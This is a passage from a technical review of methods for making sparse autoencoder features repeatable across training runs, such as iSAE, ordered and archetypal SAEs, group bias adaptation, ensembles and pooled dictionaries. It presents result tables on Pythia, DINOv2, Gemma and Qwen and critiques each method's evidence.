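| Pythia-160M: AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 | 0.292 | 0.183 |
| Pythia-160M: iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.273 | 0.114 |
| Pythia-160M: iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.132 |
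| DINOv2: TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.442 | 0.576 | 0.163 |
| DINOv2: AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.462 | 0.159 |
| DINOv2: iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.449 | 0.130 |
| DINOv2: iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.451 | 0.494 | 0.137 |

On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK alone gives the most consistent dictionaries and codes. Two AbsTopK runs share about 31 of 40 active features, compared with 23 for TopK. The L2 error falls by more than half, so the features the runs still disagree on are mostly weak. On DINOv2, the gains from AbsTopK are small.

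Some of the gain on Pythia may come from matching that ignores sign, which can pair v in one TopK run with −v in the other. The codes would then appear to disagree even if the runs had learned the same thing. The oracle solver allows negative strengths, so it could use either feature of such a pair. Matching the TopK features by signed similarity would show how much this contributes to the gain.

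On Pythia, the overlap penalty reduces the dictionary's overlap from 0.183 to 0.114, as intended. The oracle's codes become more consistent (IoU rises from 0.398 to 0.472), even though the dictionaries agree slightly less. Nelson and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that overlap affects the codes separately from any change in the dictionary's stability. But the SAE's own codes, which are the ones people use, become less consistent (IoU falls from 0.631 to 0.526). On DINOv2, the penalty improves both.

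On both models, the oracle's codes agree less between runs than the SAE's codes do, the reverse of the synthetic result. This doesn't mean the SAE's codes are better. They may agree partly because the encoders are simple. Two one-pass encoders with similar weights will treat an input similarly even if the dictionary allows several equally good codes. Orthogonal matching pursuit chooses features one by one, so a small difference between two dictionaries can change an early choice and every choice after it.

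That would also help explain why the multistep encoder lowers agreement on real activations. Nelson and colleagues instead attribute the drop to optimisation, reasoning that an encoder with such a low error must be expressive enough. They also suggest that the SAEs may be too small for the data. They didn't test any of these explanations. Training wider SAEs would be a natural first test. Because they added each change on top of the last, we don't know how the multistep encoder would perform without the penalty, or how the penalty would affect a TopK SAE.

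### Stability and error together

In their abstract for ICML 2026, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues credited a single iSAE with "lower reconstruction error and improved stability". The revised abstract makes the same claim for two versions. On synthetic data, iSAE-ME achieves both by a wide margin. On real activations, neither version clearly does:

| Compared with TopK | Squared error | IoU | L2 error of the codes | PW-MCC |
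|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSAE, Pythia-160M | 8% higher | better | better | better |
| iSAE, DINOv2 | 9% higher | better | better | better |
| iSAE-ME, Pythia-160M | 11% lower | worse | better | worse |
| iSAE-ME, DINOv2 | 12% lower | worse | worse | worse |

The iSAE-ME results on Pythia best support the joint claim. iSAE-ME runs share about as many active features as TopK runs (22 of 40 against 23), but their L2 error is much lower (0.297 against 0.492). A user who cares mainly about the strongest features would get more consistent codes and a better reconstruction, but one who only looks at which features are active would see no gain in consistency.

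These comparisons hold k fixed, which may be unfair to iSAE-ME. TopK SAEs on GPT-2 became more consistent as k fell, but their error rose. Since iSAE-ME starts with a lower error than TopK, one could reduce its k until the errors are equal and then compare consistency.

### Tests on other tasks

SAEBench is a set of standard tests for SAEs trained on language models. Nelson and colleagues ran four of its measures on their Pythia-160M SAEs:

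| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE-ME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's loss | 3.974 | 4.004 | 4.003 | 3.906 |
| Sparse probing | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.381 | 0.330 | 0.348 | 0.293 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.044 |

The loss measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations, and lower is better. It shows the same pattern as the reconstruction error, and iSAE-ME has the lowest loss. Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept, and the four models score almost the same on it.

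The spurious correlation removal test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as only male professors and female nurses. It sets the gender features to zero and measures how far the classifier's predictions shift to being based on profession. TopK does best and iSAE-ME worst. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK, because a strength of zero in TopK clearly means that a concept is absent, while in an AbsTopK SAE it can be the midpoint between two opposites.

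That explanation is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' results on the same test. AbsTopK scored higher than TopK in all eight combinations of model and layer, for instance 0.27 to 0.20 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their SAEs had more features relative to the number of dimensions and a k of about a tenth of the dimensions, and were trained on only about 120 million tokens. Nelson and colleagues also failed to reproduce the lower reconstruction error of AbsTopK, and point to possible differences in training. Nobody seems to have trained both kinds of SAE on one model with both training setups.

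Targeted probe perturbation sets the features for one concept to zero and checks whether classifiers for other concepts are unaffected. On this measure, iSAE scores 0.043 and AbsTopK scores 0.031. iSAE also leads on the other three measures, though two of those leads are only 0.001. Nelson and colleagues see these results as a hint that less overlap makes features more useful.

### Cost and outside evidence

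The penalty adds almost nothing to the training time. Nelson and colleagues estimate that the multistep encoder adds 10–15%. On Pythia-160M, training took about 5 hours for iSAE-ME and about 4 for TopK, including the time to run the language model. They say the changes scale extremely well, but they tested only one width (4,096) and one k. M grows quadratically with width, which could become a problem in the much wider SAEs that researchers train for larger models.

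They acknowledge that they studied only SAEs of the TopK family, although Gregor and LeCun designed their encoder for functions more like ReLU. They also acknowledge that code consistency on real activations remains far from perfect.

*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical analysis presented at ICLR 2026, independently supports their distinction between dictionaries and codes. It too concludes that an SAE can have the correct dictionary and reconstruct its inputs perfectly without recovering the true codes.

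Independent tests of iSAE are scarce. *Beyond SAEs* compares seven methods, including a baseline called iSAE, on CLIP, DINOv2, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with widths of up to 12,288. But it credits that baseline to a paper by Hindupur and colleagues and describes Nelson and colleagues' method elsewhere, so the two designs may not be the same. If they are, the results are discouraging, because the baseline had many dead features in some settings and the paper names ReLU and TopK as the baselines with more consistent codes.

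*Beyond SAEs* also tested how well the single best feature identifies a class of images. At the largest width, the iSAE baseline scored 0.24 on both CLIP and DINOv2, while TopK scored 0.46 and 0.43. With five features, the scores were closer, at 0.50 for the baseline and 0.53 for TopK on CLIP, and 0.47 and 0.53 on DINOv2. On the two language models, the methods were about equal even with one feature. So in the vision models, the baseline seems to spread a class over several features, while a TopK SAE captures it largely in one.

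## Which constraints make a single run more repeatable?

iSAE narrows the choice of dictionary by penalising overlap between features. Other researchers have tried to make runs agree by fixing the order of the features, tying their directions to data points, penalising large weights or controlling how often each feature is active. All four approaches raised agreement in at least one test. But runs can agree because the activations favour one dictionary, or because the method makes the same arbitrary choice every time.

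### Determined or merely repeatable

In the plane example with evenly spread data, if every run starts with a pair turned by 20 degrees and training never moves it, all runs agree perfectly, but only because they started at the same angle. If the points lie on the axes instead, runs that start at different angles can all end at the axes. Both results are repeatable, with a PW-MCC of 1, but the data determine the directions only in the second case.

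To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can vary what the runs share other than the activations, such as their starting weights. Features determined by the activations will still appear. The experimenter can also train the runs on very different data while keeping everything else shared. If they still agree almost as well, much of the agreement comes from the method.

Synthetic data would also be a natural test for all four methods below. In the synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues, TopK SAEs failed to recover the features that shared a plane. A method that only repeats an arbitrary choice could return the same directions in that plane on every run and still miss the true ones. PW-MCC would then rise without a matching rise in GT-MCC.

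### Ordered SAEs

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary but harmless, and it does not affect PW-MCC. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) simply sorts the features by mean squared strength after training. Fixing the order can therefore improve consistency only if it also affects which features the SAE learns.

A training run can be more repeatable if the first few features have to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Suppose the data lie in a plane, with a variance of 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south. Any two perpendicular features can together reconstruct the data perfectly. If the first feature must also do as well as possible alone, it should point east, which leaves an error of 1, rather than northeast, which leaves 2.5. The second feature must then point north. In 2014, Rippel and colleagues proved that this kind of training,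 called nested dropout, finds the principal components in order of variance.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, apply the idea to TopK SAEs. Their ordered SAE minimises

L = Σ p(ℓ) ‖x − A₁…ℓ z₁…ℓ‖²,

where the sum runs over prefix lengths ℓ. A₁…ℓ contains the first ℓ columns of the dictionary, z₁…ℓ the first ℓ entries of the TopK code, and p(ℓ) is the weight of that prefix. A Matryoshka SAE uses only a handful of prefixes, so features that belong to the same group can still swap places. An ordered SAE gives every prefix length some weight.

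The paper's exact recovery theorem assumes noiseless activations, non-negative codes with at most k active features, and a true dictionary with a spark above 2k. According to the theorem, every dictionary with the lowest ordered loss is then the true one, with the most frequent features first.

The theorem doesn't hold as stated. Suppose there are two true features of length 1, with directions 40 degrees apart. Each data point contains one of them at strength 1, and both are equally common. The SAE has two features and k = 1, and its ordered loss is the average squared error of two reconstructions, one using only the first feature and one using both. With the true dictionary, the first feature alone misses half of the points, for an error of 0.5, and the full reconstruction is perfect, so the ordered loss is 0.25. If the first feature instead points midway between the true ones and is active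 on every point, both errors are 0.12, so the ordered loss is 0.12. The merged feature therefore gives a lower ordered loss than the true dictionary, although the data meet the theorem's conditions. The error in the proof is the step from having the lowest ordered loss to having the lowest ordinary reconstruction error.

In this example, every well-trained run would learn the same merged first feature, so the feature is determined but wrong. The second feature is never active, so the loss doesn't determine its direction.

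The ordering by frequency is also doubtful. If the features are perpendicular, moving one forward lowers the loss in proportion to its mean squared strength over all inputs, so a feature that is half as frequent as another but twice as strong should come before it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, 5 of them active at a time. Some features were far more common than others. They trained ten runs of each design, with 100 features per SAE:

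| SAE design | Agreement between runs | Match with the true dictionary | Correlation with the true order | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The TopK runs resemble each other more than they resemble the true dictionary, so they share some of their errors. They may all have learned several versions of the most common features. The ordered runs are closer to the true dictionary than to each other. Their agreement with each other is 0.66, or about 0.81², as expected if each run's errors were independent. By this measure, the ordered SAE's features are better determined.

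The ordering may not be the reason, though. A TopK SAE faces fewer restrictions, so it should be able to reconstruct at least as well as an ordered one, yet its error was more than three times as high, which also surprised Wang and colleagues. These experiments also used a schedule that freezes the features one after another, starting with the first. In a second comparison, with 32 true features in 16 dimensions and 3 active at a time, the ordered SAE had a higher error than TopK and about the same consistency. The order of its features still correlated with the true order, at about 0.5 when all features were similarly common.

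On language models, the ordered SAE improved the order of features more than their consistency. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features and k = 80 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using nine seeds. The ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. The order of matched features had a correlation of almost 0.8 between ordered runs, against around 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes. The early features were also more consistent, but average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower than for either Matryoshka design. In Song and colleagues' tests, the Matryoshka design was less repeatable than TopK.

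Results on layer 3 of Pythia-70M help explain why the late features did badly. Wang and colleagues trained some SAEs on the Pile and others on Dolma, another large text collection. When two ordered SAEs started from the same weights but trained on different datasets, their features were in almost the same order and had a mean similarity of 0.8. With different starting weights, both the agreement in order and the similarity were much lower. The researchers suspect that the late features hardly change during training. In support of this, ordered SAEs kept their features in almost the same order from the start of training to the end, while Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes did not.

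The 0.8 therefore largely reflects repeatability, since the late features agree because they started from the same weights and disagree when the seed changes. The early features are more likely to be determined by the data, because they were more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs with random prefixes across both seeds and text collections, although the scores fell by 0.1 to 0.2 when the text differed. Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes were more consistent than ordered SAEs on this model. Training the late features for much longer, from different starting weights, would show whether the data can determine them too.

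Undertrained late features could affect another of the paper's results. Wang and colleagues used the stitching method of Leask and colleagues to add features from SAEs with 65,536 features to SAEs of the same design with 4,096. In the ordered design, 33.8% of the added features improved the reconstruction, compared with 73.8% for BatchTopK. Wang and colleagues conclude that the small ordered SAE is more complete than the small BatchTopK SAE. But if many features in the large ordered SAE have barely trained, they would add little to any SAE.

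Ordering also makes training more expensive, because it has to account for many more prefixes.

### Archetypal SAEs

The decoder directions of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere, including where there are no data. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts them by requiring each direction to be a weighted average of activations in the data, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the data.

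Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use only the cluster centres. With one feature per row, the dictionary is

D = WC + Λ.

C contains the centres and stays fixed. Training adjusts the weights W and a small correction Λ, whose length for each feature is at most a chosen limit δ. The version with this correction, called the relaxed archetypal SAE, lets features leave the hull slightly. The encoder and the sparsity rule don't change, so the constraint works with TopK and other designs.

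Fel and colleagues tested archetypal SAEs on five vision models. They write that the approach could extend to language models, but their experiments don't include any. For DINOv2, they compared dictionaries of 2,000 features over four runs:

| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs | Stable rank | Highest cosine between two features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 | 0.838 |
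| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 128.0 | 0.560 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.65 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.89 | 0.973 |

Convex NMF, an older method that also builds its features from data points, is as consistent as the archetypal SAE but reconstructs far worse. The archetypal SAE, which uses the TopK rule in this comparison, reconstructs almost as well as a plain TopK SAE and is far more consistent.

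The archetypal dictionary is more consistent across runs, but its features point in less varied directions. Stable rank measures how evenly a set of directions spreads out. The archetypal dictionary's stable rank is 5.89, which means that about a sixth of its features' total squared length lies along a single line, compared with less than a hundredth for TopK. Fel and colleagues count a low rank as a sign of structure. But at least two archetypal features are only 13 degrees apart, and features this close together can make the codes ambiguous even when dictionaries from different runs match.

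It is also unclear whether the convex hull is what makes the runs agree, because it may limit only the length of the features and not their direction. Fel and colleagues standardise their data. If this puts the mean at zero, then zero is an average of all the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size. As long as the centres span all the dimensions, a short enough step from zero in any direction stays inside the hull. Every direction is then available at some length, and a larger feature strength can make up for a shorter length. The hull can restrict direction when the data are not centred. For example, if two true features lie along the axes of a plane and are always active at strengths between 1 and 3, no average of the data points lies on an axis, so the SAE has to choose other directions.

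A simpler explanation is the shared starting point that Brzozowski and Chung criticised. The published code starts each feature at the cluster centre with the same number, so runs that use the same centres start with identical dictionaries. Some of the 0.927 may remain from that initial agreement.

Other tests suggest that archetypal features are meaningful as well as repeatable. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for them. Each SAE had exactly as many features as there were kinds of object, from 9 to 20. They checked how accurately the best feature for each object indicated whether that object was in the picture. Archetypal SAEs averaged 94–96% across four vision models, compared with 81–83% for TopK SAEs. With 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the TopK result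 is poor.

The relaxed features also lay closer than TopK features to the directions that image classifiers use to recognise their classes. With 32,000 features on ConvNeXt, the average cosine between a class direction and the nearest feature was 0.56 for the relaxed SAE and 0.17 for TopK. The advantage depended on the width and on δ. With 512 features and the same δ, the relaxed SAE scored 0.12, lower than TopK.

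These results support using data points, but they don't show that the constraint itself helps, because starting at cluster centres could produce the same benefit. To separate the two, an experiment could train some archetypal and TopK SAEs from the same centres, and others each from a different random selection of centres. If TopK SAEs also reached about 0.9 with a shared start, the start would explain most of the gain. If archetypal SAEs stayed near 0.9 with different starts, their features would be well determined. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would make the test stricter.

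### Weight regularisation

A dictionary with more features than the data can determine leaves the surplus to chance. Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, which in practice removes most of the features. Their loss for a TopK SAE is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W‖² + ‖A‖²),

but the columns of the dictionary A have length 1, so ‖A‖² is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder matrix W.

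The form of the loss may explain why features die. The penalty shrinks a feature's encoder weights at every step, while the reconstruction error can strengthen them only when the feature is active. If a feature is rarely active, its weights shrink, which makes it less likely to be among the k largest, so they shrink further. Rare features are therefore likely to die first.

Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds and values of k from 40 to 320. Adding the penalty with λ = 10⁻⁴ raised the share of live features that passed the strict test of encoder and decoder from under 2% to about 35%. It also raised the average similarity of a live feature to its best match from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

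At k = 40, only 1,699 features remained live, about a tenth of the dictionary. The number of strictly shared features therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. When features were matched by decoder direction alone, the share that matched rose from just under 10% to about 50%. If the 50% is a share of live features, the number of matches roughly halved, from about 1,600 to 850.

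The unpenalised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. Their scores of 0.32 or less are not far above chance, since 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions would have an average best match of nearly 0.2. *Neighbor Crowding* found that 64% of features were stable in SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-70M, with half the width, k = 64 and a billion training tokens. If the unpenalised SAEs needed longer training, the penalty would have less inconsistency to reduce in a fully trained SAE.

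Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering at k = 40. They took 300 live features from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of each feature. They then added each feature's direction to Pythia's activations while it continued three different prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the output had moved toward the concept in the explanation. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty (57 of 900 outputs) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

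The denominators differ because 115 of the 300 features from the penalised SAE did not get a valid explanation, and the researchers left them out. If all 115 counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance. So the penalty may have produced one group of features that are easier to steer with and another that is hard to explain. Explanations predicted steering success a little better with the penalty, as the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.14.

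Jedryszek and Crook suggest that the penalty improved steering by removing weak or redundant features and so reducing interference. At k = 40, the average overlap between live features was almost the same with and without the penalty, so the improvement didn't come from making the features more distinct.

These runs started from different random weights, so a shared start can't explain their agreement. It's still unclear whether the penalty helps the SAE find better features or only reduces their number. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that it mostly selects a suitable dictionary size. They propose training an ordinary TopK SAE with about as many features as survive the penalty. If its features recurred as often, a smaller width would give the same consistency without the penalty, but if they recurred less often, the penalty would also be influencing which features the SAE learns.

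### Group bias adaptation

In a TopK SAE, how often a feature is active depends on its competition with all the other features. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, it depends on the balance between the penalty and the reconstruction error, and this balance shifts during training. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) control each feature's activation frequency directly in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*.

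Their method, group bias adaptation, divides the features into groups, each with a target frequency. By default there are ten groups, with targets that fall in equal ratios from 10% of tokens to 0.1%, so that some features can represent common concepts and others rare ones. Each feature has a bias, a number that the encoder adds to the feature's value before setting negative values to zero. Gradient descent trains the other weights but leaves the biases alone. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts them:

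- If a feature has been active more often than its target, the rule lowers its bias by a small fraction of the feature's highest recent value.
- If a feature has hardly been active at all (on fewer than one token in a million), the rule raises its bias, using the highest values of the other features in the group as a guide.

For example, suppose a feature with a target of 1% is active on 3% of tokens, and its highest value is 0.4. If the fraction is 0.01, the feature's bias falls by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and the feature is no longer active on the tokens where it was weakest. A feature that is active on only 0.2% of tokens keeps its bias, so the target is only an upper limit.

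Chen and colleagues also prove that a single-group version of the method recovers all of the true features under certain conditions. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few true features with non-negative strengths, and they allow more true features than dimensions. The proof also relies on a wide SAE to provide good starting points, and on values that are approximately Gaussian before the encoder applies the biases.

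This theorem analyzes the training process, unlike the uniqueness theorems for spark and restricted isometry. When its conditions hold, runs agree because they find the true features. But it doesn't cover the version with several groups, and the single-group version reconstructed worse in all of the paper's language model experiments.

Their definition of identifiable features is also more lenient than one-to-one matching. Besides ignoring order and scale, it lets another dictionary split a true feature into several, as long as some positive combination of them points in nearly the same direction as the original. Feature splitting, such as separate features for "l" and "L", could therefore satisfy the definition even though it lowers PW-MCC.

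The experiments trained SAEs with about 66,000 features on 100 million tokens, using the 1,536-dimensional activations of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the same sparsity, group bias adaptation reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and clearly better than an L1 penalty. Its reconstruction and sparsity changed little between 10 and 20 groups when the highest target was large enough, so it needs less tuning than TopK or an L1 penalty.

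To measure consistency, Chen and colleagues trained three SAEs per method on the output of the feedforward network in layer 26, using text from GitHub. They counted a feature as consistent if it had a close match in both other runs. They compared only the features with the highest activations, either in absolute terms or relative to each feature's usual level. For each measure, they used the top 0.3% (about 200 features) and the top 0.05% (about 33).

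Group bias adaptation was more consistent than TopK in all four comparisons, but the L1 penalty was more consistent than group bias adaptation in three of them. Group bias adaptation led only among the roughly 33 features with the highest absolute activations. Its advantage over the L1 penalty is therefore better reconstruction rather than consistency. The L1 penalty was more consistent than TopK, as on GPT-2, although here all methods used a JumpReLU activation function.

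The comparison covers very few features, and strongly active ones may be the easiest to find again. Chen and colleagues also plotted all features for group bias adaptation and for a TopK SAE with k = 300. The two methods reconstructed about equally well, but a smaller share of the TopK features had a match above 0.9. However, k = 300 is unusually large, which may itself have made the TopK SAE less repeatable.

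The runs started from different seeds, so their agreement doesn't come from identical starting weights. But they shared the same target frequencies, which could affect how general the features are. With a target of 5%, a feature might respond to all animals, while a target of 0.1% might restrict it to cats. Runs with the same targets could therefore all learn equally general features, and runs with other targets could learn broader or narrower ones. Chen and colleagues varied the targets to study reconstruction and sparsity. Matching the features of SAEs trained with different targets would show whether the data alone determine the features or the targets also affect them.

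### The methods side by side

The scores in this table cannot be used to rank the methods, because they come from different models and widths and measure consistency in different ways. None of them measures whether the codes agree.

| Method | Test | Effect on consistency | Main cost | Experiment that would show whether features are determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered SAE | Gemma-2-2B, width 4,096, 9 seeds | Early features more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs, whole dictionary less | Slightly worse reconstruction, slower training | Train late features much longer from different starts |
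| Relaxed archetypal SAE | DINOv2, width 2,000, 4 runs | Mean similarity 0.93, against 0.54 for TopK | Some features nearly identical | Give archetypal and TopK SAEs shared and separate starts |
| Weight penalty | Pythia-70M, width 16,384, 3 seeds | About 35% of live features strictly shared, against under 2% without the penalty | About 90% of features die | Train an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 features |
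| Group bias adaptation | Qwen2.5-1.5B, width about 66,000, 3 seeds | Better than TopK, usually worse than an L1 penalty, among the most active features | No clear loss in reconstruction against TopK | Match features across different target frequencies |

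## Can several runs, other data or a changed model fix the features?

Constraining a single run can only narrow down the dictionaries that already fit the activations. To rule out more of them, researchers have used features from other runs, trained the SAE on specially chosen text, or changed the language model to suit the SAE.

### Rewarding agreement

The most direct way to make SAEs agree is to train them together, with an extra loss term that favours similar features across them. Marks, Paren and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as mutual feature regularisation. The hope is that real features will appear in several runs while mistakes differ from run to run, so that the extra term strengthens the real features.

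The agreement this produces isn't evidence that the features are right, because the SAEs are rewarded for matching whether or not their features are correct. In the evenly filled plane, every perpendicular pair of features is equally good. Two SAEs that start at 10 and 50 degrees could satisfy the reward by meeting at 30 degrees, with a PW-MCC of 1. Another two might meet at 75 degrees, also with a PW-MCC of 1. The PW-MCC between the two groups would be only 0.71, because both angles fit the data equally well.

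A fair test compares SAEs from groups that trained separately. If SAEs from different groups agree more than ordinary SAEs do, the reward has helped them find something in the activations.

### Ensembles

Ensembling uses the differences between runs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) tests two versions. In naive bagging, several SAEs that differ only in their initial weights reconstruct the same activation, and the ensemble averages their outputs. (It is "naive" because classical bagging also gives each model a different sample of the data.) In boosting, the SAEs train one after another, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, and the ensemble adds up their outputs.

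Either way, the ensemble is equivalent to one wide SAE whose dictionary combines the separate dictionaries. If two runs each represent tennis with one feature at strength 3, the bagged SAE has two tennis features, each at strength 1.5.

Bagging improves the reconstruction only because the runs make different errors, so averaging eight identical SAEs would change nothing. If the eight SAEs instead have errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8, the squared error of their average reconstruction is 17.5% lower than that of a single SAE.

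Gadgil and colleagues tested ensembles of ReLU SAEs on the small language model GELU-1L, TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. They compared each ensemble with a single expanded SAE that had the same number of features and a similar sparsity. The ensembles reconstructed activations better, were more stable across repetitions, and were better at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations.

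Stability rises partly because Gadgil and colleagues score a feature by its best match in another run, and a larger collection offers more chances of a match. A feature with a 30% chance of appearing in one run has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of eight (1 − 0.7⁸). The expanded SAE has as many features as the bagged collection, but its extra features are probably rarer ones, whereas many of the extra features from bagging are copies of features that appear in every run.

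The uniqueness theorems are unlikely to apply to a bagged dictionary, because those copies overlap heavily and tend to be active together. Boosting should produce fewer copies, which is why Gadgil and colleagues propose it. But each later SAE trains on the errors of the earlier ones, so changing the first SAE's seed changes the training data for all the rest.

### A dictionary from pooled features

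Gerasimov and colleagues also combine features from many runs, but they keep only one copy of each and return to the original width. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train several TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 from different seeds, each with 16,384 features.
2. Go through all the features in order and add each one to a pool if its cosine similarity with every feature already in the pool is below 0.7.
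3. Estimate each pooled feature's reappearance probability from the source SAEs.
4. Start a new SAE with the 16,384 pooled features that are most likely to reappear.
5. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for each source SAE.

The more source SAEs they used, the fewer unstable features the selected dictionary contained, and a modest number of sources was enough for most of its features to be stable. After the brief training, the dictionary's explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. As a control, they built another SAE from the features least likely to reappear. This control reconstructed worse than an SAE that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens.

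On SAEBench, the pooled SAE was slightly better than a standard TopK SAE at sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and had better explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse at spurious correlation removal (0.258 against 0.269) and targeted probe perturbation (0.090 against 0.107).

A rough count suggests why pooling works. In the main GPT-2 experiment, about 8,600 features in each run were stable and about 6,200 were neither stable nor unstable. The mean reappearance probability across all features was 0.75, so those 6,200 must average about 0.6. If each run contains only about 60% of such features, there must be at least 10,000 of them across all runs. Together with the stable features, they more than fill the dictionary's 16,384 places, so a pooled dictionary can replace a single run's unstable features with recurring ones that the run missed.

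This route avoids the loss in reconstruction quality that came with other remedies in the same experiments. Weighting the reconstruction error so that low-variance directions count for more also reduced instability, but made reconstruction substantially worse. Archetypal SAEs did not reach competitive reconstruction on text activations. Gerasimov and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that a single training run could be as stable without worse reconstruction.

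The final training step partly undoes the selection. In the example Gerasimov and colleagues plot, every selected feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before this step, and some fell lower afterwards. They infer that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. Another possible reason is that the pool removes near-duplicates. Two real features can have a cosine above 0.7, and if the pool keeps only one, training may move other features toward the missing one. Training the pooled SAE for much longer would show how serious the drift is. If the unstable share returned to its usual 8–10%, the stability would have come from stopping early.

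Circular evidence is also a problem here, though a milder one. The procedure selects features because they recur in the source runs, so their recurrence in those runs is not new evidence. With only four source SAEs, a feature found in one of them that has a 0.5 probability of appearing in any other run still has a 12.5% chance of appearing in all three others. Runs outside the pool would give an independent estimate of how often the features recur. A stricter test would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and match their features one-to-one after training. Even if the dictionaries agreed, both could contain errors common to all runs, such as absorption.

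### Text that the model writes itself

SAEs usually train on activations from text collected from the web or elsewhere. Some of this text may be unlike anything in the language model's own training data, and the SAE may then use features to represent the model's reactions to unfamiliar input. To avoid this, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) proposed FaithfulSAE, which trains on text the model itself generates. They found that this made features more stable across seeds, according to Gerasimov and colleagues.

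Such a gain may occur because the activations show the model's own features more clearly, or because generated text is less varied, so that an SAE of the same width has fewer things to represent and fewer ways to represent them. Training SAEs on equally repetitive text that the model didn't generate could separate these explanations. If those SAEs were as stable, the source of the text wouldn't matter.

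Training on generated text also limits what the SAE can find. A model asked to write freely will rarely produce the unusual requests that a safety audit would cover, so features that respond only to such requests would rarely or never activate on the training data. It would therefore be useful to test a FaithfulSAE on text from users as well as from the model.

### Learning from differences between texts

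Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, change the data more radically. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) trains on the difference between the activations of two texts instead of on single activations. The subtraction cancels out whatever the texts have in common. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" involve five concepts each but differ in only three. Several concepts may change at once, and nobody has to label which ones.

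The SSAE's encoder and decoder are linear apart from fixed offsets, with no ReLU or TopK step. Training minimises the error in reconstructing the differences while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in the code below a limit. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the code's L1 norm instead.

Their guarantee rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Activations are weighted sums of concept directions |
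| Independence | The directions of all concepts that ever change are linearly independent |
| Coverage | The changes in the data span every combination of these concepts |
| Diversity | For each concept, every other concept changes in some pair where this one doesn't, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously |

The SSAE must also have exactly as many features as there are changing concepts, and the limit must equal the true average number of changes per pair. The SSAE then recovers each concept's direction up to order and scale.

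The proof has two main steps. The first shows that every best solution reconstructs the differences perfectly, which is possible because the directions are independent. The learned features must therefore span the same space as the true directions, although each feature could still mix several concepts.

The second step uses sparsity to exclude the mixtures. Suppose a third of the pairs change only gender, a third change only language, and a third change both. The true code has 4/3 non-zero entries on average. If one entry responds to gender and the other to a mixture of gender and language, the first is non-zero in two-thirds of the pairs and the second in all of them, for an average of 5/3, which exceeds the limit. More generally, an entry that mixes concepts is non-zero whenever any of them changes, unless the changes cancel exactly, which has probability zero when they vary continuously.

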